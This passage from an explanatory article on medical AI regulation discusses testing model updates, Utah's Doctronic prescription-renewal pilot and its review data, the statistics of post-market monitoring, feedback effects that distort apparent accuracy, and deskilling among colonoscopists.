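| Test | The old and new versions read the same recent X-rays, from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Performance bar | Sensitivity at most one percentage point below that of the version first authorised, for each make of scanner |
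| Outside the plan | Detecting another disease, or reporting without a radiologist |
| If the update goes wrong | Hospitals return to the old version |

Testing an update matters more when the model is opaque. If a company changes one weight in a readable formula, a reviewer can see which patients the change will affect, but retraining an opaque model could alter its output for any patient. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 50 of 500 pneumonias, but only 30 of the missed cases are the same. Both versions have a sensitivity of 90%, yet the new one misses 20 cases that the old one caught. The company should report those 20 cases and look for what they have in common.

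A company can also get an inaccurate update past the test by trying often enough. If the test has a 5% chance of passing an update that is too inaccurate, and the company submits 20 such updates to independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require stronger results after each failure. It should also require new cases, because a developer who keeps using the same test images will gradually fit the model to them.

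When a product is built on another company's language model, the supplier may change that model, so the seller should have to stay on a named version until it has tested the next one. NHS England has tried planning changes in advance for a language-model tool in AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for testing new rules with companies. Templeman-Coleman (2026), in *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock*, describes the aim as more frequent and rapid updates. The MHRA plans to publish draft guidance on change plans by December 2026, and Burges Salmon reports that the MHRA will also consider how companies should document the general-purpose models they depend on.

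### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah has been trying a staged release since January 2026. An AI system from the company Doctronic asks patients about their health and decides whether to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers about 190 common drugs, but it cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

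In the first phase of Utah's prescription renewal pilot, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Later phases move to checks after the renewal is sent, and finally to random samples. Published accounts disagree about the numbers. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check a 10% sample in the second phase.

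The difference between 250 patients and 250 prescriptions per class is important. If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals of one class of drug, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at:

3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%

About one renewal in 83 could still be wrong, which would mean up to 120 a year in a class with 10,000 annual renewals. If the 250 are instead patients using any of the 190 drugs, the review covers an average of little more than one patient per drug and provides almost no evidence about drugs that few people take.

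The first five months were not free of disagreement anyway:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Requests in which the AI recommended renewal | 72% |
| Recommended renewals that the first doctor accepted | 91% |
| Recommended renewals that the first or second doctor accepted | 97% |
| Requests that the AI passed to a doctor instead | 28% |
| Such referrals that doctors called overly cautious | 31% |

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that when the first doctor did not accept a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and in about 22 of these neither doctor would be satisfied with the information. In the later phases, renewals like those 22 would go to the pharmacy before any doctor saw them.

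The 97% agreement rate is generous. A second doctor reviewed the cases the first had queried, which could only raise the rate. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they might have had no way to notice if it had failed to ask about a new symptom. Utah's AI office has started an independent review.

Most of the disagreements between Doctronic's system and its doctors may have been harmless. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also says there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. Agreement between the AI and a doctor does not show that patients are more likely to keep taking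 their medicine, which is the point of making renewals easier.

Before the launch, Doctronic had told Utah that its AI matched doctors in 99.2% of cases, based on 500 urgent care cases that the company had reviewed itself, not on renewals. That figure can't be compared directly with the 91%, but it was a poor guide to how often a doctor would want more information before renewing a prescription, which was reason enough to have the supervised phase.

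In April the state's Medical Licensing Board, which says it heard about the pilot only after it had begun, asked for it to be suspended. The board argued that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects. This is a good objection if the alternative is a proper appointment, but weaker if the patient would otherwise get a hurried approval from a busy clinic or run out of tablets.

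Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, worries about "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted system without the scrutiny the original version received. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has already said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since some of its referrals were too cautious. That might help patients, but a less cautious version will approve cases that the tested version would have referred to a doctor, and the first 250 reviews provide little evidence about those cases. Doctors should review a new batch of renewals after such a change.

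Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase around August 2026, seven months after it started. A licensed practitioner had to authorise every renewal. The results so far therefore come from an AI with a practitioner checking each case, and they can't show how the AI would perform unsupervised, although news reports often call the system autonomous.

### Can monitoring make up for weaker evidence?

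The FDA's discussion paper describes accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Whether patients would benefit depends largely on how quickly monitoring would detect a fault.

Take the model from the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 87%, and suppose that a change of scanner lowers it to 80%. The hospital wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the fall. The standard formula gives the number of confirmed cases of disease it needs:

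*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.87 × 0.13) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20)) ÷ (0.87 − 0.80)]² ≈ 160

If 5% of patients have the disease, finding 160 cases means fully checking 160 ÷ 0.05 = 3,200 patients. Each of them needs a reliable test, including those the model has cleared. Few hospitals could afford to do that for everyone, and checking only a random sample takes longer:

| Share of patients the hospital checks | Patients seen before it has enough cases | Extra cases missed among unchecked patients |
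|---|---|---|
| All | 3,200 | 0 |
| 10% | 32,000 | about 100 |
| 1% | 320,000 | about 1,100 |

Following up only the patients whom the model flags is much cheaper, but it hardly helps to detect the fall in sensitivity. With a specificity of 91%, that fall would lower the positive predictive value from 34% to 32%, which a doctor dealing with the alerts would not notice.

Hospitals can detect a problem with a model sooner by pooling their results, provided that the same problem affects all of them. If 20 hospitals of equal size pool their data and the model gets worse at only one, the combined sensitivity falls by about a third of a percentage point.

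Monitoring is a poor substitute for estimating before release how often the model misses disease. A company that skipped this step would be using its first few thousand patients to find out. Hospitals may also fail to monitor the model at all, as seems to have happened with Epic's sepsis model in the years before the Michigan study.

The trade makes more sense for draft reports, because each correction a radiologist makes is a check on the draft, and a hospital can count hundreds of corrections in a week. Monitoring is also the only realistic way to find harms too rare for a trial to detect. Regulators could sensibly accept uncertainty about the rate of one-in-50,000 errors if they had already seen good evidence on common errors and could withdraw the product quickly.

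### When a useful model looks worse

These calculations assume that the hospital can tell which patients really had the disease. When a model predicts future illness, acting on the prediction can change whether the patient becomes ill.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients will develop a dangerous infection unless they get early treatment. The model flags 435 of them, along with 855 patients who would have stayed well. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents 60% of the infections, or 261. The hospital then compares the alerts with its records:

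| | If nobody acted on the alerts | After doctors acted on them |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed the infection | 500 | 239 |
| Of these, patients the model had flagged | 435 | 174 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 87% | 73% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 34% | 13% |

The model is just as good as before and has spared 261 people an infection. A hospital that watched only these percentages would conclude that the model had broken down, and might switch it off. Sending the records to the company for retraining could do even more damage, because the new version could learn that patients like those 261 are at low risk and stop flagging them. The pneumonia data made asthma look protective for much the same reason.

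Monitoring can also overstate a model's performance. If doctors order the definitive test only for patients with an alert, they will find no disease in anyone else, and the model's sensitivity will appear to be 100%.

A diagnosis that someone can check at the time is easier to monitor than a prediction. A second radiologist can read a random sample of X-rays without seeing the model's output, and later treatment can't change what the X-rays showed. To monitor predictions, the hospital needs to compare patients whose doctors got the alerts with patients whose doctors did not. It could introduce the model ward by ward in random order and count infections among all patients, flagged or not. Once every ward has the model, the hospital can no longer make that comparison, and if the alerts seem to work, withholding them for some patients to restore it would be hard to justify.

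### When doctors lose practice

Hospitals may also judge a model by comparing it with clinicians working alone. This becomes misleading if using the model makes the clinicians worse.

The best-known evidence comes from Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After the introduction, the doctors used AI for only some examinations. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

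That is a worrying drop for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, but the study doesn't prove that AI caused it. Doctors weren't randomly assigned to work with or without AI over the whole period, and there was no comparison group of similar doctors who never used it. The centres were also much busier afterwards, with 1,382 colonoscopies in all, compared with 795 before. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI. The size of the fall is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Three months is too short to show whether the doctors would have recovered, or what happens to trainees who learn with AI from the start.

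If the effect is real, it could make a mediocre tool look good. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 25% of patients when they use some AI tool. The tool seems to help because they now manage only 22.4% alone, but patients are worse off than before it arrived, when doctors managed 28.4%. Hospitals can guard against this by measuring their clinicians' unaided performance before they introduce a model and comparing later results with that figure.

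Hospitals would also need to maintain doctors' ability to work without the tool, for instance by having them do so on some days and testing them on stored cases. Otherwise a hospital that discovers a fault in its model may no longer be able to switch it off safely.
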